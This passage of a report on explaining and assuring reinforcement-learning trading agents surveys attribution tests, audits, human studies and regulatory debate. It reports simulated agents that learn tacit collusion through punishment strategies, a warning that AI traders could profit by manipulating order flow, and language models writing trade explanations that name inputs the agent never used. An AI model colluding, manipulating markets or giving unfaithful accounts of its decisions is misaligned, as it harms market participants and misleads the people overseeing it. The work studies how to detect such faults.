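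It makes sense that history matters here, because an agent that knows only the current price and its own sales can work out how much its rival has sold in total, but not when. Earlier prices show the timing, which the agent needs to respond to a rival that speeds up or slows down.

Comparing costs revealed the change because the benchmarks measure what both agents achieve together, whereas an attribution covers one network at a time. An agent that merely follows trends could equally have a high attribution to past prices.

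The evidence is limited because each attribution plot comes from a single illustrative run, and because the third version adds history and also uses a different type of network. Running that version with the history blanked out would separate the effects of the two changes.

As Koulouris and Campajola write it, the reward subtracts a penalty for an agent's own large trades, on top of the price impact. That penalty favours even selling. By the paper's price formulas, the competitive schedule under such a reward would cost each agent about 13.3, which is already between the two benchmarks. Some of the apparent cooperation could therefore be competition under a slightly different goal, although this wouldn't explain why mainly the agents with history moved in that direction.

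A benchmark can also mislead, as a baseline can. In another experiment, the agents had to fix their whole schedules in advance, so they could not react to each other. When temporary price impact fell only on the agent that caused it, the agents' costs were below the competitive benchmark for that market, which looked like cooperation. But their schedules almost matched the competitive schedule for the original market, where both agents bear the temporary impact. Koulouris and Campajola attribute this to the agents' limited information.

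### Collusion without an agreement

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators that use reinforcement learning to decide how aggressively to trade on private information. The speculators learned to hold back, and earned more than they would have under competition, without agreement, communication or intent. Prices therefore reflected less of their information, and the market became less liquid, meaning that trades moved the price more.

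Dou and colleagues identify two ways this can happen. When random trading adds little noise to prices and many investors ignore information, the agents learn price triggers. Each trades cautiously as long as the price moves as expected, and trades aggressively for a while if the price suggests that a rival has stopped trading cautiously. In other conditions, the cause is a bias in learning. An agent that tries aggressive trading and has bad luck drops the strategy and rarely tests it again. If all the agents learn this way, they become too cautious.

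Similarly, *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) reports that Cont and Xiong found that competing market-making agents settled on spreads above the competitive level.

The simulations produced higher profits and less informative prices, whether or not this is called collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word, asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. That is a fair point and may matter in court, but a better reason for caution is that the evidence comes from simulations. Goldstein (2026) told a European Central Bank forum that empirical analysis is not readily available because of limits on data.

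A tester can find out whether agents punish each other by forcing one of them to depart from its usual behaviour. Banerjee (2023), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, did this with agents that sell competing products. Across 100 training runs, the agents' average price was 11.75% above the competitive level. Banerjee then changed one seller's price for five periods. The other seller generally lowered its price after a cut and raised it after an increase.

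In a second test, both sellers started at a high price, one was made to undercut the other once, and then both followed their learned policies. The seller that cut its price lost more from the punishment that followed than it had gained from the cut. Banerjee then trained new agents in a market where a seller that made a deep enough cut kept some guaranteed buyers during the punishment. The same cut became profitable, and the average price fell to 6.23% above the competitive level. This is good evidence that the threat of punishment had been keeping prices high.

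High prices alone would not have established that. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained a different type of pricing agent and found that learned punishments made a one-period deviation unprofitable in 36% of simulations.

A firm could adapt the test to an execution agent by running it against copies of itself, making one copy sell fast for a single step, and recording what the others do and which copies end up worse off. The test would detect price triggers but could miss the learning bias, because agents that are merely too cautious need not react to anything. To detect that bias, the firm would also have to compare profits with a competitive benchmark. Koulouris and Campajola made that comparison but did not force a deviation in the agents with history, so it is unknown whether those agents punish each other.

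The learning bias could also be hard to notice from inside one firm. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, warns that agents trained on similar data may make the same errors, which would then no longer cancel out across the market. If two firms compared attributions, they would find that their agents respond to the same inputs, and they might be reassured by this.

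Manipulation raises a similar difficulty, because it depends on how an order affects other traders. In an earlier version of their paper, quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, Dou and colleagues warned that informed AI traders could profit by "strategically manipulating low order flows". An attribution could look the same for such an order as for an innocent one. A tester with a simulator could instead run the agent twice, once with other traders reacting to its orders and once with those traders unable to see them. If the profit disappears in the second run, the agent was profiting from those reactions, and someone should investigate how.

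### What the agent does next

Whether a trade is good depends partly on what the agent does afterwards. *When Is Inaction a Mistake?* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies this for decisions not to trade. In its simulated market, a hidden signal predicts the next return and fades by about a tenth at each step. The agent sees a noisy version of the signal and can hold one unit, owe one unit or hold nothing. Changing its position by one unit costs 1.5 times the average gain the signal predicts for one step.

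Suppose the signal predicts a gain of 1 in the next step, and the predicted gain shrinks by 10% with each step after that. An agent that buys and holds for five steps gains about 4.1, pays 3 in trading costs and makes 1.1. An agent that buys and then sells after one step gains 1, pays the same 3 and loses 2. The first action, and any correct attribution for it, could be the same for both agents.

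Zeng and colleagues trained 50 policies with PPO and compared them with a reference policy computed from the known rules of the market. They looked for states in which trading was the better choice under the reference policy but the trained policy was more than 90% likely not to trade. The missed advantage is the extra reward expected from trading in those states, calculated under the reference policy. They flagged a policy if it missed more than a tenth of the available advantage. The audit has four stages. The results here are for the noisiest version of the signal.

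| Stage | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the reference disagree with the policy in states the policy actually reaches? | 49 of 50 policies flagged |
| 2 | Does it still disagree when it must judge from the policy's current inputs, without the earlier observations? | 38 of 50 flagged |
| 3 | Would changing one decision help if the old policy then took over again? | No, for 99.3% of the missed advantage in flagged policies |
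| 4 | Would it help to use a new rule at every step? | Yes, for all 50 policies |

The third and fourth results differ because a different policy makes the decisions after each trade. The reference's valuation of a trade assumes that the reference will also make all the later decisions. In the third stage the old policy makes them, and its actions turn almost all of the expected advantage into a loss. In the fourth stage the new rule makes them, so the agent can benefit from its trades, and the average gain was 0.245 per step. A more cautious rule, chosen on the assumption that the old policy would resume, also improved all 50 policies, but by only 0.024.

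A trader supervising the agent might think it has wrongly held back, override that one decision and then return control to the agent. In this market, such overrides would mostly have lost money, even though the trader was right that the policy was poor. The trader could not have foreseen this from an attribution for the original decision, because it describes why the agent held back, not what the agent would do with a position it had not chosen.

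Zeng and colleagues tested the audit on rules they had built with known faults. One lacked information, one took the wrong actions and one followed a correct action with bad decisions. The measurements changed as expected each time. But the first three stages need a reference policy, which requires a model of the market. Nobody has an exact model of real prices, so a firm would have to rely on a simulator.

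Zeng and colleagues applied only the idea behind the fourth stage to real data, using 50 policies trained on Bitcoin prices from 2021 to 2023. When a policy was very likely to stay put but buying or selling pressure was strong, a hand-written rule took a position in the direction of the pressure and kept it for an hour. In 2025 this improved the average daily result by 1.35 percentage points, and 46 of the 50 policies did better. Results before costs got slightly worse, so all the improvement came from lower trading costs, probably because the hour-long hold made the policies trade less. They also point out that never trading earns zero, and that beating a poor policy doesn't establish a profit.

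### Markets unlike the training data

Two agents can respond to the same inputs and still perform very differently when the market changes. *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary and robust market-making agents, both of which choose the price and size of their quotes every minute. A robust agent learns to choose quotes that perform well even under the worst of many market models close to the estimated one.

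Shapley values for the two types were broadly similar on four US stocks. The number and size of recent trades, the imbalance between buying and selling, and the time to the close mattered most for both. The clearest exception was the food company McCormick in 2020, where robust training changed the weights considerably.

Chen and colleagues trained the agents on 144 days from 2019 and tested them on 48 days from the start of March 2020, when the pandemic hit markets. For each stock, they used earlier data to pick two robust agents, one for its profit and one for its Sharpe ratio. The table gives Sharpe ratios from the test.

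| Stock | Ordinary agent | Robust agent picked for profit | Robust agent picked for Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1.87 | 4.55 | 5.52 |
| Tesla | 1.57 | 2.41 | 3.95 |
| Twilio | −0.08 | 0.43 | −0.27 |
| McCormick | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.79 |

Robust training changed the Sharpe ratios substantially for Apple and Tesla, which are heavily traded, but the Shapley profiles differed little. The profiles differed most for McCormick, even though its Sharpe ratios were nearly the same. The comparison is only approximate, because Chen and colleagues calculated the Shapley values for the robust agents that did best in the test period, which were not necessarily the ones in the table. A higher Sharpe ratio also did not always mean more profit. The robust Apple agent with a ratio of 5.52 earned about half as much as the ordinary one, but far more steadily.

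Shapley values can miss a difference like this because they measure departures from an agent's average output. Suppose one agent quotes a size of 0.5 + 0.2*x* and another quotes 0.3 + 0.2*x*, where *x* measures recent buying and averages zero. The Shapley value of *x* is the same for both agents in every state. But the second agent's quotes are 40% smaller on average, so it will usually build up smaller positions. Among the real agents, Chen and colleagues found that the robust ones differed mainly by quoting smaller sizes and cutting them more sharply near the close.

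Chen and colleagues trained agents in a normal market and then stress-tested them in simulation with a persistent surge of sell orders. The ordinary agent finished the day with an average inventory of 125, compared with 53 for the robust one. Their average profits were almost equal (2,587 and 2,575), but the standard deviation of profit was 201 for the ordinary agent and 110 for the robust one. In another test, traders accepted the agents' quotes less often than in training, and the robust agent earned 10% less than the ordinary one. A firm should know that the robust agent's caution can reduce profit before choosing it.

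These tests cover only the kinds of stress someone thought to include. Even on historical data, Chen and colleagues had to assume a formula for how often other traders accept a quote. Their market has no competing market makers and no better-informed traders who exploit mispriced quotes, and both could matter a lot in a real crisis.

### What the agent remembers

The market makers receive a rolling window of recent values for each variable, so an attribution can assign credit to something that happened a few minutes ago. A recurrent network instead keeps a set of internal numbers, which it updates at every step and uses with the new inputs to choose an action. The current inputs may therefore contain no trace of the event that caused an order.

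A small example makes this concrete. An agent normally buys half of its remaining shares at each step. It adjusts that share by a memory *m*, which it updates from a price signal *x*:

new *m* = 0.8 × old *m* + 0.2*x*

share to buy = 0.5 + new *m*

The memory starts at zero. The price then falls sharply once (*x* = −1) and stays flat.

| Step | Price signal | Memory | Share of remaining order bought |
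|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.200 | 30.0% |
| 2 | 0 | −0.160 | 34.0% |
| 3 | 0 | −0.128 | 37.2% |

At the third step, an analyst might explain the order using the current signal, with a baseline of zero and the memory held fixed. The signal equals its baseline, so both integrated gradients and Shapley values assign it zero. The attributions pass the check that they sum to the change in output, which is also zero. But the agent is buying 37.2% of its remaining shares instead of 50%, entirely because of a price fall two steps earlier.

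The analyst could treat the memory as another input, which would receive the whole −0.128. But a real network's memory may consist of hundreds of numbers with no obvious meaning, so tracing the output back through the earlier steps is more informative. The signal at the first step then gets −1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.128, which correctly identifies the cause. This requires the firm to keep a record of every input since the memory was last reset, not just a log of the state at the moment of the trade.

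Supplying the history as ordinary inputs avoids the hidden memory, but the agent may not use it well. Zeng and colleagues compared agents that saw only the latest noisy observation, the last eight observations, or a running estimate of the hidden signal from a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements.

| What the agent saw | Policies flagged, out of 50 | Average missed advantage |
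|---|---|---|
| Latest observation | 49 | 0.243 |
| Last eight observations | 38 | 0.252 |
| Running estimate | 23 | 0.127 |

With eight observations, fewer policies crossed the threshold, but the average missed advantage did not fall. The running estimate cut it by about half, but that estimate is itself a form of memory. With the settings Zeng and colleagues used, the latest observation supplies about 30% of the estimate, and the other 70% comes from a prediction based on earlier observations. An attribution that gives the estimate most of the credit doesn't show which observations were responsible.

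A tester can look for hidden memory by switching off any deliberate randomness in the agent and replaying two different histories that end with the same current inputs. If the agent places different orders, the difference must come from what it has stored. Resetting the memory to zero is quicker, but a network that has been trading for hours may never have had an empty memory at that time of day, so its response could be as unrepresentative as its response to a price of zero.

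The same approach would suit the two selling agents of Koulouris and Campajola, although their history is an explicit input. The rival would sell most of its shares early in one replay and late in the other, but it would have sold the same total by the time of the test. The current price, the time and the agent's own unsold shares would then be the same in both replays, so any difference in the agent's next order would measure how it responds to the timing of its rival's sales.

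## What traders, clients and supervisors do with explanations

The tests described so far compare an attribution with the network, so they do not show whether reading the attribution helps a person make better decisions. Researchers test that by giving people different explanations of the same decisions and comparing what those people do. Most of these experiments involve loans or video games, and the results depend heavily on whether the researchers measured people's decisions or only their opinions.

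### More explanation, worse judgement

The largest experiment on explanations in finance is reported in *Credit where credit is due* (2025), a research note from the FCA, the UK regulator. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each five loan applications that an algorithm had helped to decide. Participants accepted or challenged each decision and earned money for correct answers.

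Two of the decisions were right and three were wrongful refusals. In one, the algorithm used false data, a debt-collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In another, it relied entirely on the applicant's debt-collection record and did not take into account an income of £180,000. In the last, it did not take into account an income of £280,000.

Belton and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of four explanations. The control version listed all the data available to the algorithm but not how the algorithm used it. The "features" version listed only the inputs the algorithm used, with their importance and direction, so it is the closest of the four to an attribution. A third version combined elements of both, and a fourth added the exact decision rule.

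| | Data only | Features | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the refusal based on false data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on one input | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Correct judgements, all five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

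People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but made worse judgments. Of these people, 83% to 85% could name the most important input, compared with 67% of the control group, so they had taken in the information. Belton and colleagues hypothesize that people who see an algorithm's logic check whether the algorithm followed it instead of asking whether the logic makes sense, but the experiment did not test the cause.

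The overall scores depend on the mix of cases. All of the harm came from two of the five decisions, and the explanations made no significant difference when the decision was right. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the features version was better than no explanation. But the groups were large and randomly assigned, so the differences between them are unlikely to be due to chance.

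A similar problem could arise with a trading agent. An attribution for the execution agent of Espana and colleagues would list its five inputs, and a reader might check that the agent's order fits them without asking about something the agent can't see, such as news that has just halted trading in a competitor's shares. The missing news would be the same kind of fault as the missing income, which participants found hardest to spot.

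### Finding a fault in an agent

Explanations have done better when the task was to find out what an agent relied on. Greydanus and colleagues showed non-experts videos of two agents playing Breakout, one sound and one that had learned to depend on "hint pixels", coloured dots the researchers had added to the screen. After watching the videos without saliency maps, 67.7% of participants thought the flawed agent was using the ball. After watching them again with the maps, the same share said it was using the dots. At that point 58.1% rated the sound agent as more robust, and participants generally said the maps had changed their minds.

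The researchers knew what the fault was, so this is good evidence that the maps helped people find it. However, everyone saw the maps on the second viewing, and some might have noticed more the second time anyway. The dots were also an unusually visible fault. The nearest equivalent in trading is a data error that leaks tomorrow's price into today's inputs. A very large attribution for that input would probably alert a developer, but undue reliance on one of twenty correlated prices would be much harder to see.

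*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) compared saliency maps with reward bars, which divide each Q-value into its parts, such as damage to friendly units and enemy forts destroyed. The agent played a strategy game, and four groups of participants saw maps, bars, both or neither. The agent's forecasts had a fault, called paranoia in the study, because the agent had learned while still making exploratory moves. Only eight participants pointed it out, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the groups were about the same size and reward bars made no difference, the chance of all eight having seen them is about 1 in 256.

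The evidence for saliency maps was weaker. Fifteen participants mentioned that the agent changed its behaviour when it expected to die, and ten of them had seen maps. If the groups were equal in size and maps had no effect, ten or more of the fifteen would come from the map group about 15% of the time.

Reward bars would suit an execution agent, because its Q-value could be divided into the expected cost of buying at worse prices and the expected penalty for shares left unbought. A developer who saw a large expected penalty with nine minutes left and few shares to buy would know that something was wrong with the forecast. An attribution to the inputs can't show this. But the developer would have to train a separate estimate for each part of the reward.

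### Predicting the next action

Someone who understands an agent should be able to predict what it will do. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) tested this with Pac-Man. Participants saw three successive frames, as screenshots or as saliency maps that highlighted whole objects, and predicted the next move. In one case, 60% of those who saw the maps predicted that Pac-Man would keep moving down towards the pellets.

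The study concludes that people could link the maps to the game. This does not show that the maps describe the agent correctly, because one of the study's measures was how well participants' explanations agreed with the maps. A participant who repeated a misleading map would have scored well on that measure.

In the strategy game, participants predicted which of four quadrants the agent would attack next, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The published argument for the explanations relies more on what people noticed about the agent than on how well they predicted its moves. Neither study is good evidence that people can predict an agent's next action better from saliency maps than from watching it.

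A prediction test for a trading agent would need a different comparison. If the agent buys nothing at 70% of its decisions, a person who always predicts "nothing" will be right 70% of the time without understanding the agent. A test that counts only exact matches would also treat a prediction of 5,900 shares the same as a prediction of zero when the agent buys 6,000. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) examines a similar problem in games with many moves by comparing the strategy game, which has four options, with a game that has 144.

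### Turning attributions into prose

Attribution charts are hard to read without training, so some developers ask a language model to describe them in words. *Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading* (Portelli, 2026), a master's dissertation at the University of Malta, applies this approach to four agents that traded the 30 Dow Jones stocks. Portelli selected 144 trading decisions and gave three language models the market indicators, the agent's action, the resulting reward and the output of several explanation methods. The models wrote explanations for novices and for experts.

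A program counted how often each text mentioned an indicator not on the list allowed for that decision. The table shows these mentions as a share of all the indicators named.

| Model | Intended reader | Basic prompt | Prompt with examples | Prompt with historical context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Expert | 10.6% | 17.1% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Novice | 41.9% | 25.2% | 20.9% |
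| GPT-4o | Expert | 0.8% | 7.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | Novice | 3.5% | 9.3% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Expert | 3.7% | 1.3% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Novice | 4.4% | 14.1% | 25.9% |

The highest rate, 43.5%, came from Claude Sonnet 4 when it wrote for novices about what would have changed the decision. Examples raised the rate in four of the six rows and historical context raised it in five, although Portelli reports that both tended to reduce such errors. Newer models have replaced all three, so the rates may be out of date. A firm would have to measure the rate for its own model and prompt, because both made a large difference here.

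The count also misses important errors. Suppose a model generates the explanation that the toy policy ordered 6,000 shares mainly because the price was low and partly because time was short. This text would get a perfect score because both inputs are on the allowed list, even though it reverses their importance. The count may also be too harsh, since some of the mentions it treats as errors could be harmless synonyms.

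Another of Portelli's measures is whether the tone of the text matches the trade's result. This rewards hindsight, because the agent did not know the result when it placed the order. A faithful explanation of a losing trade may sound just as positive as one of a winning trade.

Portelli then asked 12 people classed as novices, all with some background in finance, to read seven pairs of charts and narratives. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.38 to statements that an explanation was clear, but only 3.13 to statements that they would trust it in real trading. Eleven of the 12 said they would want both a chart and a narrative in a trading assistant. When asked which format best helped them reconstruct the agent's reasoning, seven chose both and five chose the narrative alone.

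These answers are useful for designing a display, but they measure plausibility. Participants did not have to predict a trade or find a fault, and Portelli showed them no deliberately wrong narratives. The study therefore can't establish whether readers notice errors. Participants also always saw the chart before the narrative, so part of the narrative's appeal may come from reading about something they had just seen.

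An explanation can be easy to understand but unfaithful to the agent. The chart that most participants found easiest to understand without a narrative was a decision tree that imitated an agent's choices to buy, hold or sell. Yet a reader who followed Portelli's trees perfectly would have predicted the agents' choices only about 49% to 58% of the time. Always guessing an agent's most common action would have matched between 34% and 45% of the choices used to build the trees.

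### How a story can form around any attribution

Portelli also compared how different methods ranked the indicators by their contribution to returns. Integrated gradients and SHAP largely agreed, with rank correlations of at least 0.86. The rankings from simple gradients and SHAP were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.05. A language model could have written an equally fluent explanation from either ranking.

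In finance, people can find a reason for almost any pattern. If an agent buys after a price rise, a reader can say it is following the trend, and if it buys after a fall, that it has found a bargain. De la Rica Escudero and colleagues built their story about Alibaba's results and Apple's shares around a SHAP plot in the same way. A reader's sense that an explanation fits is therefore weak evidence that it is correct, because a different attribution would probably have seemed to fit too.

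An experiment can measure how weak a check people's judgement is by showing some of them a false explanation. For the toy policy's order of 6,000 shares, the true explanation gives 0.4 to urgency and 0.2 to cheapness, and a false one could swap the two values. They would still add up to 0.6, so the false explanation would pass the completeness check, and it would look just as professional.

A tester could randomly assign reviewers to three groups, which see real attributions, shuffled attributions or none. All of them judge the same orders, some of which contain faults that the tester has planted. The comparison separates several possibilities:

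- If reviewers are as confident with shuffled attributions as with real ones, their confidence does not depend on the content.
- If they find more faults with real attributions than with shuffled ones, the content helps.
- If real and shuffled attributions both beat having none, reviewers may simply be looking more carefully because they have something to read.

The tester must also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects every order will catch every fault. The groups must be large enough too. To reliably distinguish a detection rate of 60% from one of 70%, the test needs about 350 independent judgements of faulty orders in each group, far more than 12 readers could supply in a short session.

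The same design works for prose explanations. The tester could swap two inputs, reverse the direction of an effect or invent an indicator, then ask readers to find the error with the chart beside them. Neither Portelli nor Belton and colleagues ran such a test. In the loan experiment, the faults were in the decisions, and the explanations described the algorithm accurately. The closest evidence comes from the chess experiment of Puri and colleagues, in which players did worse with some saliency maps than with none, even though they could see the board.

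### Which readers have been shown to benefit

The best evidence that explanations help is for developers looking for faults. It comes from studies using video games, and the participants were not professional developers, but their task was similar to finding faults in a trading agent. Misleading explanations are also less of a problem for developers than for most other readers, because developers can test an idea by changing the input and running the agent again, then discard it if it fails.

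A risk manager decides whether the agent should trade, and under what limits. None of these experiments tested that decision. The loan experiment gives some reason for concern, because the extra information made people more willing to let certain faulty decisions stand. In a June 2026 consultation, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed that firms train all staff to recognise over-reliance on AI, and that the people who test and audit AI systems stay independent of those who develop them. Independence helps reviewers resist pressure to approve a system, but they can still find a wrong explanation convincing.

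A supervisor reconstructing an incident has more time than a reviewer on a trading desk and can ask for the stored network and its inputs, but the main difficulty is knowing what to collect. The June edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describes a proposal from members of the consortium, a forum for firms and officials. After a failure, a firm would identify its type, find the signals that reveal it, determine the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it and apply controls prepared in advance. An attribution could be part of that evidence, but no experiment described here tested whether it helps investigators find the right cause.

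Clients choosing a product need to compare costs, results and risks. The FCA has evidence that automated advice can help. Bahr reports in *FCA: Debt management a 'promising domain' for robo-advice* that a simple tool significantly improved borrowers' repayment decisions in an online trial with nearly 3,500 people. Many participants said they would pay more for the tool than it saved them. But they were managing debts, not investments, and the trial did not test explanations of the advice. Comparable trials with investors are hard to find, and an investor could not use a ranking of inputs to work out which of two services charges less or loses less in a crisis.

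### The 2026 debate on human review

Many firms and regulators rely on a "human in the loop", a person who reviews an AI system's decisions and can stop them. Explanations are meant to make that review possible. In 2026, officials and firms openly questioned whether such review can work for systems that act quickly and on their own.

In February, firms told the Bank of England that their existing controls were under strain (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*). According to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), participants in the Bank's discussions said that traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as AI systems spread, and they wanted more testing and monitoring and firm limits on outcomes. In May, executives from the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having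 a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, took up the subject in June in a speech to central bankers. She argues more broadly in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that AI capabilities are advancing faster than before. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her as describing reliance on a human to review every agent action as "unlikely to be realistic". Members of the Bank's consortium made the same point that month and suggested wargaming, in which firms simulate bad outcomes to see how a system responds. The minutes present this as the members' view, not Bank policy.

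Other authorities continue to press for human oversight. The European Banking Authority has been meeting national regulators to ensure that bankers adequately supervise work done by AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). The FSB's consultation also keeps human oversight. According to Linklaters' summary, the amount of oversight should depend on each use's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability.

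These positions are closer than they first appear, because Breeden objected to relying on a person for all of an agent's actions, which the FSB does not propose. The disagreement is mostly about where people should intervene, and there the sceptics have the stronger case, at least in trading. An agent that acts every 25 seconds, as the one trained by Espana and colleagues can, makes 1,224 decisions in a trading day of eight and a half hours. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than ten hours to check one day's trading in a single stock, and most of the orders would have gone through before the review.

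Checking a sample is feasible but finds few rare faults. If 12 of the 1,224 decisions are faulty and a reviewer checks 50 at random, the chance of seeing at least one faulty decision is about 39%. If the reviewer recognises 60% of the faults, roughly the average for participants who received the decision rule in the loan experiment, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 26%. Professional reviewers may well recognise more faults than members of the public, but with a sample of 50 their chance of catching one can't exceed about 39%.

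One alternative is to require human approval only for a few important actions. Shaping Tomorrow describes a World Economic Forum proposal for pause points before high-stakes decisions. In trading, a firm could let the agent place small orders freely and require approval for any order above a set size. The reviewer would have time to examine each large order but would miss a fault spread across many small ones.

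IOSCO, the global body of securities regulators, notes that some of its members are experimenting with AI systems that oversee other AI systems, as Shaping Tomorrow also reports. Such a system could examine every order, but a language model that checks attributions could miss a false explanation as easily as a person does. A firm would therefore need to test it with shuffled attributions too.

The Bank of England is also exploring ways to shut down AI trading in an emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). A person may still have to decide when to use the switch, but they can base that decision on losses, positions and market prices, without an explanation of why the agent placed each order.

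## Building an assurance case for a trading agent

Before a firm lets an agent trade, it needs grounds for expecting the agent to behave acceptably. Engineers in other industries set out such grounds in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. In *Annexe 5*, guidance that is now under review, the UK's data-protection regulator (the ICO) describes an assurance case for AI as a set of claims, arguments and evidence.

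A claim is a statement about a property of the system, such as "the agent finishes its orders on time". The evidence might be the results of 20,000 simulated orders. The argument is the reason those results support the claim, for example that the simulated market resembles the one in which the agent will trade. If the simulator reproduces only one French share from 2010 to 2012, the claim can be wrong even if the results are accurate.

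*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls an objection of this kind a defeater and records it in the case next to the step it challenges. An unanswered defeater shows the argument is incomplete.

### Precedents from reactors and a simulated vehicle

Bloomfield and Wetherilt (2012), in *Computer trading and systemic risk*, compared computer trading with nuclear power for the UK government. The British nuclear industry requires careful development of the software that shuts down a reactor, followed by independent checks of the result. Bloomfield and Wetherilt sum up this approach as "Do everything and do it at least twice". Financial markets also had controls that halted trading, but no formal way of stating how reliable those controls had to be.

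*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent example, in which an assurance process was applied to a simulated delivery vehicle trained with reinforcement learning. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. One team trained and tested the vehicle, and a separate team wrote its own tests, which the developers could not see while they worked.

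| Test | Missions that reached the goal | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Independent test, 500 missions | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Independent test starting near the obstacle, 250 missions | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed the one that started it in a difficult position, so Imrie and colleagues advised revising the training and test plans. With 250 missions, a vehicle whose true rate is 60% could easily score 57.6% by chance, and the developers' 60.2% is equally weak evidence of a pass. An average of 15.5 time steps also doesn't show that every mission stayed below 20. A trading firm that copies this process should run enough tests to determine whether the agent passes, and should measure the worst cases if its claim is about them.

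### Four claims about the order-buying agent

Suppose a broker wants to run the execution agent of Espana and colleagues in a live market. Its case could make four claims.

| Claim | What attribution contributes | What else the broker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores a forbidden input | A high score is a reason to investigate; a low score settles nothing | Removal of the input or a test of its effect, and a search for substitutes |
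| It finishes orders on time | Ideas about which states to test | Completion rates, including from difficult starting points |
| It stays within its limits under stress | Almost nothing | Limits outside the network, and tests of those limits |
| It does not disrupt the market | A sign that rising prices make it buy more | Simulated traders who react, a cap on its share of trading, and live monitoring |

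### An input the agent must not use

The broker may know that another client is about to place a large buy order, and market-abuse law generally forbids trading ahead of it. Suppose a developer nevertheless includes the broker's pending orders among the agent's inputs. In 1% of states, a large pending order makes the agent buy 3,000 extra shares, and in the rest the input has no effect. The input's average contribution is 30 shares per decision, so it would rank near the bottom of a chart of average attributions, even though the agent would be trading ahead of a client in one decision out of 100.

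Removing the input and retraining the agent gives much stronger evidence, because a network can't respond directly to a number it never receives. The broker then only has to prove that the field is missing from the data feed, which doesn't require interpreting the network.

If retraining is impractical, the broker can test the input's effect. The tester takes saved states, changes only the pending orders, holds any deliberate randomness fixed and counts how many of the agent's orders change. A test of 3,000 randomly chosen states would almost certainly find a fault that affects 1% of such states. If no order changes, the broker can conclude with 95% confidence that the input affects the agent's order in fewer than 0.1% of them. The test could miss a rarer fault, which removing the input would eliminate.

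Neither approach deals with permitted inputs that are correlated with forbidden ones. Suppose the volume of bids is high in 80% of states with a pending client order but in only 10% of the others. An agent that never sees pending orders buys all its remaining shares when bid volume is high, and half of them otherwise. With 10,000 shares left, it buys 9,000 on average when a client's order is pending and 5,500 when none is, so its orders still vary with the forbidden information through a permitted input.

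Whether this is misconduct depends largely on where the substitute comes from. Every trader can see the public bid volume and respond to it. But if the agent's figure includes orders that the broker has received and not yet sent to the market, the agent still receives the forbidden information, even though the broker has removed the original input.

The broker can look for substitutes for the forbidden information by training a separate model to predict that information from the permitted inputs. If the model succeeds, someone must trace the source of each input that helped it. A result no better than chance is reassuring, although a better model might still find a connection. The broker may be able to defend only a narrower claim, that in training and in use the agent receives only public market data and the details of the order it is executing. Records of the data feeds support that claim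 better than any analysis of the network.

### Finishing on time

Espana and colleagues' agent left its order unfinished in nine of 20,000 runs (0.045%). Allowing for chance, the true rate in that simulator is very probably below 0.08%. This is direct evidence of how often the agent completes its orders, and an attribution would add little to it. A gradient could help a developer find weak spots, such as states near the deadline where time hardly affects the choice of action.

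An overall rate can hide difficult cases, as it did for the vehicle, so a tester should also start the agent with 50 seconds left, 20 shares to buy and few on offer, and report those results separately.

The broker could add a rule outside the network that buys whatever remains of the order at the last decision. That would strengthen the claim about completion, but the forced purchase might be large and push up the price. If a price limit blocks the purchase, the order stays unfinished. The broker therefore must decide which claim takes priority, for example by promising to finish on time unless the price exceeds the client's limit.

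### Staying within limits

*AI in Trading* (2026), from the market-led standards body FMSB, describes price collars, maximum order sizes and position limits as controls that sit outside the AI model and check its output before it reaches the market. FMSB expects complex models to be hard to explain in practice, and would rather see firms monitor outputs and maintain independent controls. Its members have an interest in showing that their existing controls are enough, but the reasoning is sound for a claim about trading limits.

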